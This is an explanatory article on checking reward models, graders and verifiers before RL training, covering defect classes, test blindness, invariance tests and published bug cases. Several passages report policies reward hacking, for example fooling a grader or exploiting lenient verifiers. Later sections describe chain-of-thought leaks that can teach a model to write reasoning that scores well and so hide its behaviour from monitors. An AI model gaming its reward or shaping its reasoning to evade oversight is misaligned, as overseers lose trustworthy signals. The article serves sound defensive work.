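# Sanity checks for reward models and preference pipelines before training

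## What is a reward signal, and what can be checked before a model is trained on it?

A reward signal is a number that tells a training algorithm how good a language model's output was. Large language models first learn to predict text and then usually learn to imitate example answers. Most then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes replies that are scored, and the algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores can come from a model fitted to human judgements, a second language model with grading instructions, or a program that checks the answer. In every case the policy learns to produce whatever scores well, so training carries any defect in the scores into the policy.

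Checking a reward signal before training can save a lot of compute. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from 2025, took four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. Scoring a few hundred test replies before training takes almost no compute by comparison.

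### One pair, from prompt to score

The best-documented reward signals start from comparisons between replies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described an early OpenAI pipeline built on such comparisons, and the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made it the standard method. For *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline from scratch and documented more than 20 details that matter in practice. A summary is therefore a convenient example.

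A preference pair consists of a prompt and two replies, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, the prompt might be a long Reddit post and the replies two summaries of it written by a language model. A labeller reads both summaries and picks the better one, which becomes the chosen reply. The label is a noisy opinion; InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save reading time, they ranked four to nine replies per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Many developers now use a language model as the labeller. The RLHF Book reprints a prompt for this purpose, which includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the replies.

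Software then turns the pair into tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes as input. In Huang and colleagues' pipeline, the code puts the post into a template and, if the result exceeds 512 tokens, tries to drop the last paragraph. It adds an end marker after the summary and pads the sequence to a fixed length. Chat models also need a template, with markers showing whether the user or the assistant wrote each message. The labeller sees none of these changes, so if the post is shortened, the labeller may have judged the whole post while the reward model receives only part of it, and no later step will reveal the mismatch.

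The reward model is usually a copy of the model that has learned to imitate example answers, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It produces a number at every token, and the convention is to keep only the one at the end marker. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the value is 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier and −4.87 at the start of the reply. Code that reads the wrong position can therefore return a wrong score without any obvious sign of an error, because the number still looks ordinary.

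### From labels to margins

To fit the reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, and fitting adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

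Suppose the chosen summary scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference, or *margin*, is 1.0, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller picked the other summary, the margin would be −1.0, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. (A margin of 1 happens to match the InstructGPT agreement rate. If labellers split 73 to 27 on a pair, a margin of about 1 is the right answer, and a larger one would be overconfident.)

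The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A raw score of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself or next to a 1.4 on a different prompt, so a sensible test compares replies to the same prompt.

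Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1. The choice of zero point matters when these scores are combined with other signals. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. This was a penalty because −1 was one standard deviation below average on their scale. If the scores had averaged −3, the same −1 would have been above average and would have rewarded those continuations.

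### What the policy does with the score

With the reward model frozen, the policy writes replies to new prompts, and the reward model scores them with no human involved. The training algorithm then makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Developers may add other signals to the reward model's score, and the balance between them is easy to get wrong. In a course lecture on an update that made a chatbot flatter its users, Lambert describes one signal overpowering the primary rewards.

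Most pipelines also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where x is the prompt, y the reply and π the policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of drifting. In code, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty spreads over the tokens.

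This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by the exponential of the reward over β, so small errors in the reward become large ones. If the reward model scores a reply too high by ε, the reply's odds end up too high by a factor of e^(ε/β). Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03 for Reddit summaries. At that setting, an error of 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation on their scale, multiplies the odds by 28.

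Training searches for replies that score high. Some replies score high because they are good and others because the reward model is wrong about them, and training cannot distinguish between the two. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and trained on a sentiment classifier alone, the policy produced strings like "easily easily easily".

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the whole effect. A starting model has three possible replies, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the bad one 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times some irrelevant feature. Let that feature be worth 1 on the bad reply and 0 on the others, and the rewards come to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The optimum formula then gives:

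| Setting | Good / middling / bad reply | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% / 13% / 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% / 2% / 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% / 0% / 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward climbs all the way down the table. Quality rises, then collapses.

Two things make this less severe. First, real policies stop short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million training samples, though more training largely closed it. Second, some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is off by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks every reply correctly and cannot misdirect the search. Errors matter when they correlate with something the policy can do more of.

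### Graders, verifiers, and no reward model at all

A *grader* is a language model that receives the output and scoring instructions and returns a score. A *verifier* is an ordinary program, such as one that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs unit tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective above covers both human-preference and verifiable rewards, which differ only in the source of r. The exponential applies to rewards from any of these sources.

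Verifiers and graders can both err. Mathematics verifiers often add a reward for correct formatting to the reward for a correct answer, so a policy can raise its score through formatting alone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on school mathematics problems in which the policy learned to fool its grader and the true reward collapsed, even though the grader had access to the correct answers. Both models were tiny by current standards, so this may be harder with larger models. The paper also reports that some recent projects drop the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. The formula then no longer discourages the policy from moving far from its starting model, so training depends more on the verifier's quality.

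Direct preference methods train the policy without a separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β times the logarithm of a ratio, the policy's probability for a reply divided by the starting model's. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss lets the policy learn directly from the preference pairs. This is simpler and takes less compute, but it leaves no frozen scorer to test before the policy is trained. A developer can inspect the pairs beforehand, but can inspect the policy and compute its implied reward only after training. Direct methods also over-optimise, as Lambert notes in the textbook's chapter on the subject.

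### Why a defective run looks healthy

A bad reward usually causes no visible failure, because the training algorithm needs one number per reply and runs just as well on a wrong number as on a right one. The main curve that developers watch during training plots the reward signal, so any error in the signal is also in the curve. In 2019 a bug at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward, and the team noticed only once training had finished.

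*Better Call Reward*, an October 2026 paper on legal reasoning models, describes a training run in which the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That is a drop from 42 correct answers to 28 on a small sample, but over the full run the policy's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320 questions.

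New prompts do not help if the same reward model scores them. Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the policy learns to earn more reward on both old and new prompts, but the reward measures the wrong thing.

However, there is some evidence that defects leave traces in training metrics. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted faults in 768 training runs on an arithmetic task and built a detector that used signals such as reward, KL and reply length. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms) was 88% on obvious faults and 74% on subtle ones. But the reward-hacking faults pushed the reward curve up, which most people would read as good news. The detector also relied on comparison with healthy runs of the same task, which a developer with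 a new reward signal doesn't have.

Checks on the reward also miss faults elsewhere in the training code. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) documents a one-line error in TRL, a widely used training library, that corrupted the policy updates while the loss fell and the metrics improved. Testing the scorer could not have revealed the error, which a contributor found by comparing the code with a published specification.

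### Three moments for a check

Checks can start before the reward model is trained, when there are only texts and labels. A developer can read the pairs, confirm that the "chosen" column holds the preferred replies, and print exactly what the model will receive. These checks need a fixed dataset. Ziegler and colleagues at first collected labels while the policy was training, and often discovered drops in label quality only after the run. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, partly so that developers could work on the reward model in isolation.

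Once the reward model exists and before the policy trains on it, a developer can test it on any replies, including pairs with an obvious right order, held-out comparisons, and replies written to provoke a particular bias. With a grader or a verifier, the work starts at this stage, since there may be nothing to fit. Most checks that take little effort are done at this stage. Their weakness is that the test replies come from the starting model or from what the tester thinks to write. In the three-reply example above, the faulty reward correctly orders 92% of the pairs that the starting model would produce, because that model rarely produces the bad reply.

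A short trial run changes that, since the policy begins to move towards whatever the reward favours. The developer can then compare a saved copy with the starting model to see how far it has drifted. According to Lambert, a very large KL between the two can itself point to a bug. A brief trial would have been enough for the legal-reasoning run, which lost a third of its accuracy within the first tenth of its steps, but it will not always be enough. If a trial run ended at the β = 0.1 row of the table, both average reward and average quality would be up, and the only warning would be that a bad reply had become more frequent, rising from 2% to 9% of replies.

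## What kinds of defects occur, and what does each do to the reward?

An irrelevant feature that earns reward, as in the three-reply example, is only one kind of defect. Training uses the reward signal to compare replies to the same prompt, so a defect's effect depends on how it changes that comparison. Suppose three replies deserve scores of 2, 1 and 0. A defect that changes these to 0, 1 and 2 reverses the order, and training then favours the worst reply. One that changes them to 1, 0.5 and 0 affects only the scale. A defect can also leave those three scores correct but give a 3 to a worthless fourth reply, which the policy currently writes once in ten thousand attempts. This error is rare at first, but training can make it common.

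A pure change of scale is the mildest of these. In the formula for the optimal policy, halving every reward does the same as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to its starting model. Some algorithms cancel scale altogether. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula behind GRPO, a common algorithm for training against verifiers. GRPO draws a group of replies to one prompt and converts each reward into

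$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

(plus a tiny constant in the denominator). Scores of 2, 1, 0 and scores of 1, 0.5, 0 come out the same.

Scale matters when a fault shrinks some differences between rewards and not others. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes two such faults, planted in a small treasure-hunting game. One clips the rewards, which removes the difference between large and small treasures. The other cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, which gives the agent reason to stay near small ones rather than travel.

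### Eight defect classes

The examples in this table are invented. The last column concerns test data that was collected, labelled and loaded in the same way as the training data.

| Class | Example | What changes | Does the test data share the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reversal | A script reads "1 = best" ratings as "5 = best" | Order, everywhere or in one slice of the data | Yes |
| 2. Missing input | A grader marks answers about a 40-page contract but receives only three pages | Order, wherever the missing part would decide it | Yes |
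| 3. Leaked input | A grader meant to mark the final answer also receives the reasoning, which ends "I am certain of this" | Order, between replies that differ in the leaked part | Yes |
| 4. Format fault | The code reads the score one token too early | Order, more or less at random | Only if the test runs the same code as training |
| 5. Accidental feature | A reward for a warm tone pays extra for exclamation marks | Order, mostly between replies of similar quality | Usually |
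| 6. Wrong weights | A bonus for brevity outweighs correctness | Order, when the signals disagree | No, if the test scores each signal separately |
| 7. Lenient verifier | A checker accepts any reply that contains the right number somewhere | Rare cases, at first | Yes, if the verifier labelled the test data |
| 8. Wrong target | Labellers with no time to check facts pick the more confident answer | Order, wherever confidence and truth diverge | Yes |

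A reversal can cover the whole signal, like OpenAI's 2019 sign error, or one slice. If it covers only part of a slice, it acts as a change of scale. Take a kind of prompt on which labellers prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1. If a script swaps the labels on a random fraction f of these pairs, the recorded preference for A becomes

$$0.73\,(1-f) + 0.27\,f$$

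With a quarter of the labels swapped, the better response is labeled as preferred in 61.5% of pairs, and the best-fitting margin falls from 1 to 0.47. The margin is 0 with half the labels swapped and turns negative beyond that, reaching −1 when the script swaps every label. The swapped share within each slice therefore matters more than the share across the whole dataset, because a bug that affects 5% of all pairs may affect every pair on one topic.

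With missing or leaked input, the scorer may work exactly as designed, but on the wrong text. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* documents a missing-input case in a published experiment. Leaked-input cases at OpenAI are the subject of Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and the same AI safety organisation covers Anthropic's in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. ("CoT" is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

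Leaked input can improve a reward model's test results. Suppose the preferred replies in a dataset mostly came from a newer model, and the template includes the name of the model that wrote each reply. The reward model can then use the name to identify the preferred reply, even in held-out pairs. During policy training, every reply carries the same name, so the reward model can no longer use it to tell better replies from worse ones.

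A small format fault can make the code read the reward from the wrong token. The code that Huang and colleagues describe finds the end marker by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. Many developers use the end marker itself as padding, which Huang and colleagues advise against because the model may never learn to stop. With this search rule, the code would also mistake the end marker for the first padding token and read the score at the last word of the reply. In their example, it would return 0.24 instead of 0.65. A missing end marker is more serious because the reply's score is then undefined, as training never fitted the values at other positions. *muPRL* (2024), a study of real faults in reinforcement learning programs, has a category for this kind of fault, in which the reward function does not cover everything the agent might do.

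An accidental feature and a wrong target look alike in the policy's behaviour, because in both cases the policy learns something nobody asked for. One way to tell them apart is to show labellers two replies that differ only in the feature. If the labellers have no preference, their labels were fine and the scorer picked up a coincidence. If they prefer the reply with the feature, the scorer learned their preference correctly and the problem is what they were rewarding. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental feature in a reward for a chatbot's personality. OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project had a wrong target, because its labellers favoured copied sentences.

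Developers can easily set the wrong weights by accident because a signal's influence depends on its variance as well as its nominal weight. Suppose a developer adds two unrelated signals with equal weight, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5. Their variances are 1 and 25, so the second signal accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variation in the total. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes combined rewards collapsing onto the component with the highest variance. Verma recommends giving the secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. Rescaling every component to the same variance failed in Verma's experiments because it destroyed the priority of correctness over everything else. A real example of wrong weights is OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, whose mixture of reward signals Willison (2025) discusses in a blog post.

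### When a rare error stops being rare

The harm a lenient verifier does depends more on whether the policy can learn to cause its errors than on how often it errs.

Random errors are fairly benign. If a verifier accepts a share FP of wrong answers and rejects a share FN of right ones, with no pattern to either, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - FP - FN$$

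With FP at 10% and FN at 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7. These errors rescale the average rewards, and right answers rank below wrong ones only if J is negative. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. J was only 0.2 in the flipped case. But a positive J does not guarantee that training will work. In the same study, another model collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

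*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deals with systematic errors, which a model may learn to trigger or avoid. Gupta and Joshi summarise arithmetic experiments on such errors. When a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the trigger was instead an answer beginning with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no comparable damage, because the policy didn't exploit it. The drop in accuracy tracked the extra reward the trigger earned multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start of training.

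Real verifier bugs tend to be systematic. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists short, plausible mistakes such as treating the first number in a reply as the answer, checking that a tool call has the required fields without checking their contents, and accepting printed text as proof that a program works. Each mistake makes the verifier accept a recognisable family of wrong replies.

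### The running example: a swapped 5%

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs from several sources, one of which supplies 5,000 pairs, all about safety. In a typical safety pair, the prompt asks for help with something dangerous, and the labeller prefers a reply that refuses and suggests a safer course over one that gives the instructions. The safety source stores the preferred reply in the second column, but the data loader assumes it is in the first, as it is in the other sources. The loader therefore swaps "chosen" and "rejected" for these 5,000 pairs.

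No other source covers safety, so nothing in the data contradicts the swapped labels. The reward model learns sensible preferences on 95% of the pairs, but on dangerous requests it learns to score the harmful reply higher. Nothing crashes, and every record in the file is well formed. In the table's terms, this is a reversal confined to one slice of the data.

### Why a shared fault hides itself

The developer now holds out a random tenth of the loaded pairs as a test set. About 500 of these are safety pairs, which the loader has also swapped. On a typical safety pair, the reward model scores the harmful reply higher and the swapped label marks that reply as better, so the pair counts as correct.

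The cancellation occurs with any fault shared by the training and test labels. Let s be +1 where the loader keeps the right order and −1 where it swaps. A reward model that fits its data well learns s times the true preference, and the test compares this with s times the true preference, so the two factors multiply to s², which is 1 either way. Held-out accuracy therefore measures agreement between the reward model and the pipeline's labels. It can reveal that the model failed to learn those labels, but not that both sets of labels contain the same fault.

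More varied test data doesn't fix this by itself. In the summarisation dataset that Huang and colleagues used, the training pairs come from 47 match-ups between models and the validation pairs from 241. That variety is a good test of whether the reward model scores unfamiliar summaries well, but it doesn't test the template and truncation code, because the same code processed both sets.

Missing input is a partial exception. If a language model produced the labels from the same cut-off text, the fault cancels as before. If people read the whole text but the scorer received the cut-off version, the labels contain information that the scorer lacks, and accuracy falls. But the developer doesn't know what accuracy to expect, and may mistake a low figure for ordinary disagreement between labellers.

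Test data avoids a fault only if it enters the pipeline after the step that causes it, or comes from somewhere else. A safety pair that the developer writes by hand and passes straight to the reward model skips the loader, so it would expose the swap. It would still go through the tokeniser, so a truncation bug there would affect it too.

Tests can also miss faults in the inputs a reward model receives during policy training. Developers usually test the model in the software that fitted it, but policy training builds the inputs with different code. Verma describes runs in which training and evaluation used different chat templates, and the reward rose while evaluation results fell. Huang and colleagues risked a similar mismatch because their reward model learned from sequences padded on the right, while policy training needed padding on the left. They compared the two and found a negligible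 average difference of about 0.0005 for their largest model.

### Bugs and wrong specifications

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) separates failures of problem definition from failures of implementation. An implementation bug makes code do something its author did not intend. When the specification is wrong, the code does what its author intended, but that intention poorly describes what the developers wanted. The distinction makes no difference to training, because the policy optimises whatever reward the code computes.

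Reversals, format faults, and missing or leaked inputs are nearly always bugs. Wrong targets and most wrong weights are specification problems. Lenient verifiers can be bugs or specification problems. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a verifier error only if the developers wanted valid reasoning, not just the right number.

A wrong target passes every test of the code because the expected results come from the specification. The specification requires the reward model to give the higher score to whichever reply the labellers preferred. If the labellers pick the more confident reply, a reward model that scores it higher therefore passes. The loader, template and sign are all correct, and held-out accuracy may be excellent. Only information from outside the pipeline can reveal the problem, such as judgements from a second group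 of labellers with time to look up the facts.

Even a formal proof may not address the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi note that the core of the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures that problem.

### What ordinary unit tests can cover

A unit test calls one function with a fixed input and compares the result with a known answer. Several published lists of reinforcement learning bugs give a sense of how much such tests can catch. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) describes itself as the first taxonomy of real faults in such programs, and *muPRL* later added new types. Verma's catalogue is closer to language models and draws on the author's own runs and the issue trackers of popular training libraries.

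| Published bug | Can a unit test catch it? |
|---|---|
| The reward function returns nothing, and the trainer silently records 0 (Verma) | Yes: require a number |
| Padding counts towards the loss when a reply never ends (Verma) | Yes: use a short reply with known padding |
| The checker gives 0 to a correct answer written as a fraction instead of a decimal (Verma) | Yes: list equivalent forms |
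| The checker accepts the first number in the reply (Ray) | Yes: put the right number first and a wrong final answer after it |
| Input features change order after a code clean-up (Bista) | Yes: compare with a stored list |
| Training and evaluation use different chat templates (Verma) | Yes, if the test compares the two finished texts |
| One component dominates a combined reward (Verma) | No: this depends on the spread of real scores |
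| The reward function is a poor description of the task (*muPRL*) | No: there is no agreed right answer to test against |

Most of the testable bugs can be tested in a few lines, and several of them would otherwise run for weeks without an error message. A unit test could also catch the bug in the running example by loading one record from the safety source and checking that the refusal ends up in the "chosen" column. But a test on a record from any other source will pass, and a developer who knew to test the safety source separately would probably have noticed the column order already.

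Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that a reward will work well in training. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a bug in a reward model that compared pairs of video clips. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during fitting, was switching off different parts for each clip, so the model did not process the two clips identically. A unit test could have caught the bug, but fixing it broke training completely, even though the reward model's prediction accuracy looked exactly the same as before.

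## Does the scorer receive the right input, and nothing else?

Missing input, leaked input and format faults all arise between the stored data and the scorer, so a developer can check for all three by inspecting the text just before the scorer runs. Every template, truncation rule and padding step has run by then, so that text is exactly what the reward will depend on.

### Reading what arrives

The easiest check is to print the exact input the scorer receives and read it. For a reward model, the printout should include the token IDs, the decoded text with special tokens left in, and the position where the code reads the score. For a grader, it should show the whole message after the template is filled in, and for a verifier, the values the function receives. The printout has to come from the code that training will use, not from a separate test script. It should be read to the end, because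 truncation usually removes the end of a text and leaves the opening lines looking normal.

A reader can check whether the text is missing anything by asking if a careful person could score the reply from it alone. It is harder to check whether the text contains anything that person should ignore, because the reader has to know what the developers meant to keep out. For example, a reader without instructions could easily approve a transcript that includes the policy's reasoning, because it looks more complete than one without it.

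Labels need printing too. In the running example, the loader swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 5,000 safety pairs, but every reply still reaches the reward model whole and in the right template. Someone who reads only the replies will find nothing wrong. If the labels were printed above the replies, they would see dangerous instructions marked "chosen".

Printing the tokenised inputs can reveal faults that are nearly invisible in ordinary text. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a bug investigation by the maintainers of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They printed a batch of five tokenised inputs for a public reward model with 7 billion parameters. Three ended with the end marker, as they should. The other two ended with ordinary word tokens because the tokeniser had truncated them without restoring the end marker,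 even though the setting to add one was on. As a result, the library had no correct position at which to read the score for those two inputs.

The output is also worth printing. The library class that most people use for reward models returns one number per category, and an ordinary reward model needs exactly one category. Interconnects found that many public reward models have more than one. A few need the extra categories to score several qualities separately, but for the rest it is unclear which number is the reward.

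### Changing what should not matter

In an *invariance test*, you change something that should not affect the score and check whether the score changes. The bug report that started this search was an accidental invariance test of batch size, the number of texts processed at once. On one dataset, the same reward model agreed with 42.9% of the labels in batches of one, 47.6% in batches of two and 48.0% in batches of three.

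The maintainers then put five copies of the same text into one batch. A working model scored every copy −1.11. A model from the DeBERTa family scored them −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. The library had no working batch code for that family, but it raised no warning or error. Scores for identical texts differed by more than 0.7, so the ranking of two replies with close scores could depend on their positions in the batch.

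Some variation remained even in models without this bug. After switching off truncation and moving the padding to the left, the maintainers measured several models on 985 prompts:

| Reward model | Agreement, batches of 1 | Batches of 5 | Batches of 20 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and correctly set up | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 2.64 |
| Older, wrong number of categories | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0.82 |
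| Cost model, right template | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% | −0.16 |
| Cost model, wrong template | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% | −0.09 |

The last two rows show the model from the bug report, in which a high score marks a *worse* reply, so agreement below 50% is unsurprising. The wrong template removed nearly half of the margin but made agreement look slightly better, so anyone choosing a template by agreement would have chosen the wrong one. The older model's low agreement may be partly due to its extra categories, but it is also a weaker model, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

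Interconnects puts the unavoidable error at 1–3% for most results of this kind, largely because of small numerical differences in how the hardware computes the scores. Noise can reverse a pair only when it exceeds the margin, so the maintainers expected models with wide margins to be steadier. The table barely supports this, since the number of correct pairs changed by 11 for the strong model and by 10 for the older one between batches of one and batches of twenty. Even with an average margin of 2.64, the pairs with margins close to zero still flip.

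Any invariance test needs a noise level for comparison. Redwood Research's piece on Anthropic's training errors describes one for detecting leaked reasoning. The tester samples transcripts at random, changes only the chain of thought and reruns the reward function. If scores vary between runs even on the same transcript, the tester looks for changes larger than that variation.

A test for leaks should compare the average size of the score changes, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the average change. Suppose a grader using a ten-point scale can see the reasoning, and edits to the reasoning raise the score by one point on half the transcripts and lower it by one point on the other half. The average change is zero, but the average size of the change is one point. If re-scoring unaltered transcripts moves the score by an average of only 0.4 points in either direction, the leak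 is clear.

A tester can avoid noise in the scores by checking the scorer's input instead. The tester puts a nonsense word in the field that the scorer should not receive, runs the pipeline and searches the scorer's input for the word. This finds a leak even when the leak doesn't change the score. It fails when other software rewrites the field on the way, for example when a model summarises the transcript for the scorer, but comparing scores can still catch that kind of leak.

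### Changing what should matter

The opposite test changes something that the score ought to depend on. If a grader marks answers about a 40-page contract, the tester can change the notice period on page 30 so that a correct answer becomes wrong, then check that the score falls. If the grader's scores normally vary a little between runs, the tester needs several scores, because a single unchanged one could be chance. A reward model's scores usually vary less, so if the score stays the same to the last digit, the model almost certainly never received the altered page.

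A test like this would have quickly exposed the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025). The paper reported that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at convincing people but no better at the task. In one experiment, the policy received a long story, a question about it and two possible answers, and had to pick an answer and argue for it. The researchers who re-examined the paper in ICLR Blogposts had set out to build on it. They reran the original code and at first got the original result, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell somewhat.

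Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The reviewers checked the starting checkpoint and found that it already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which the original team had not known.

Counting how often a model answers "A" and "B" takes a minute and gives an upper limit on its accuracy. If "B" is the right answer to half the questions, a model that answers "B" 88.5% of the time can be right on at most 61.5% of them, which is the 50% where "B" is correct plus the 11.5% where it answers "A". If it answers "B" 98% of the time, the limit is 52%, barely above guessing.

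Because of the count, the reviewers checked the code and found that it cut every story after 482 tokens, although the policy, a Llama 2 model, could have read 4,096. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story.

The reviewers gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened one, the question and the answers, and asked whether the shortened story still held enough information to answer the question. For the vast majority of questions, it did not. This *sufficiency test* works for any scorer that reads documents, and a person can check a few of the verdicts by hand.

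With the inputs cut like this, the policy usually didn't have enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model didn't have enough to check it. Training could still make the arguments sound better, and inventing a quotation didn't lower the policy's reward.

The reviewers then fixed the experiment for one of its two reward models, a general one trained on chatbot preferences. They switched to a newer policy that could read the full stories, gave those stories to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. This time reward and accuracy rose together.

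That result alone doesn't show which change helped, so the reviewers removed the story text again, as in the original study (truncated for the policy, absent for the reward model), and kept the other two changes. Accuracy was much lower than with the full stories, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which was the pattern they had set out to explain. The re-examination's summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text, which is more than the experiment supports. The missing text clearly reduced accuracy, but the original decline also seems to have needed the older model, the lack of reasoning, or both. The reviewers, who had an academic budget, did not test those separately; one run took eight A100 GPUs about three days. They also did not repeat the original study's tests on people.

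The same paper had a programming task that limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens. In a check worth copying, the reviewers added an end-of-text phrase to every description, truncated the descriptions to the limit, and counted how many still contained the phrase. About 30% did not.

The original authors defended their work, replying that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The reviewers answered that the paper mentions neither choice, and that the judges in the earlier study the authors drew on had other information to use.

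The paper's defence works better for the reward model than for the policy. Labellers do run out of time, so a reward model that imitates them reflects a deliberate choice of the wrong target, not a bug. But labellers' time limits don't justify withholding most of the story from the policy, which has to answer. Printing an input next to the paper's description of the experiment would have made the mismatch obvious.

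### When the scorer sees the reasoning

Leaked input can do harm even when the scores look right. Developers read a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. If the reward depends on that text, the policy learns to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the reward while trying to keep it out.

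Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). In some cases the code passed the chain of thought to preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models. The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

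Before the run, Anthropic checked its training environments for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between prompts and rewards. It fixed numerous problems, but the leak remained. A task can have a sensible prompt and a reward that is hard to cheat, and still pass the reward code a field it shouldn't receive.

Redwood Research describes an earlier leak, caused by a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6. It exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks Anthropic should have changed its process after that leak.

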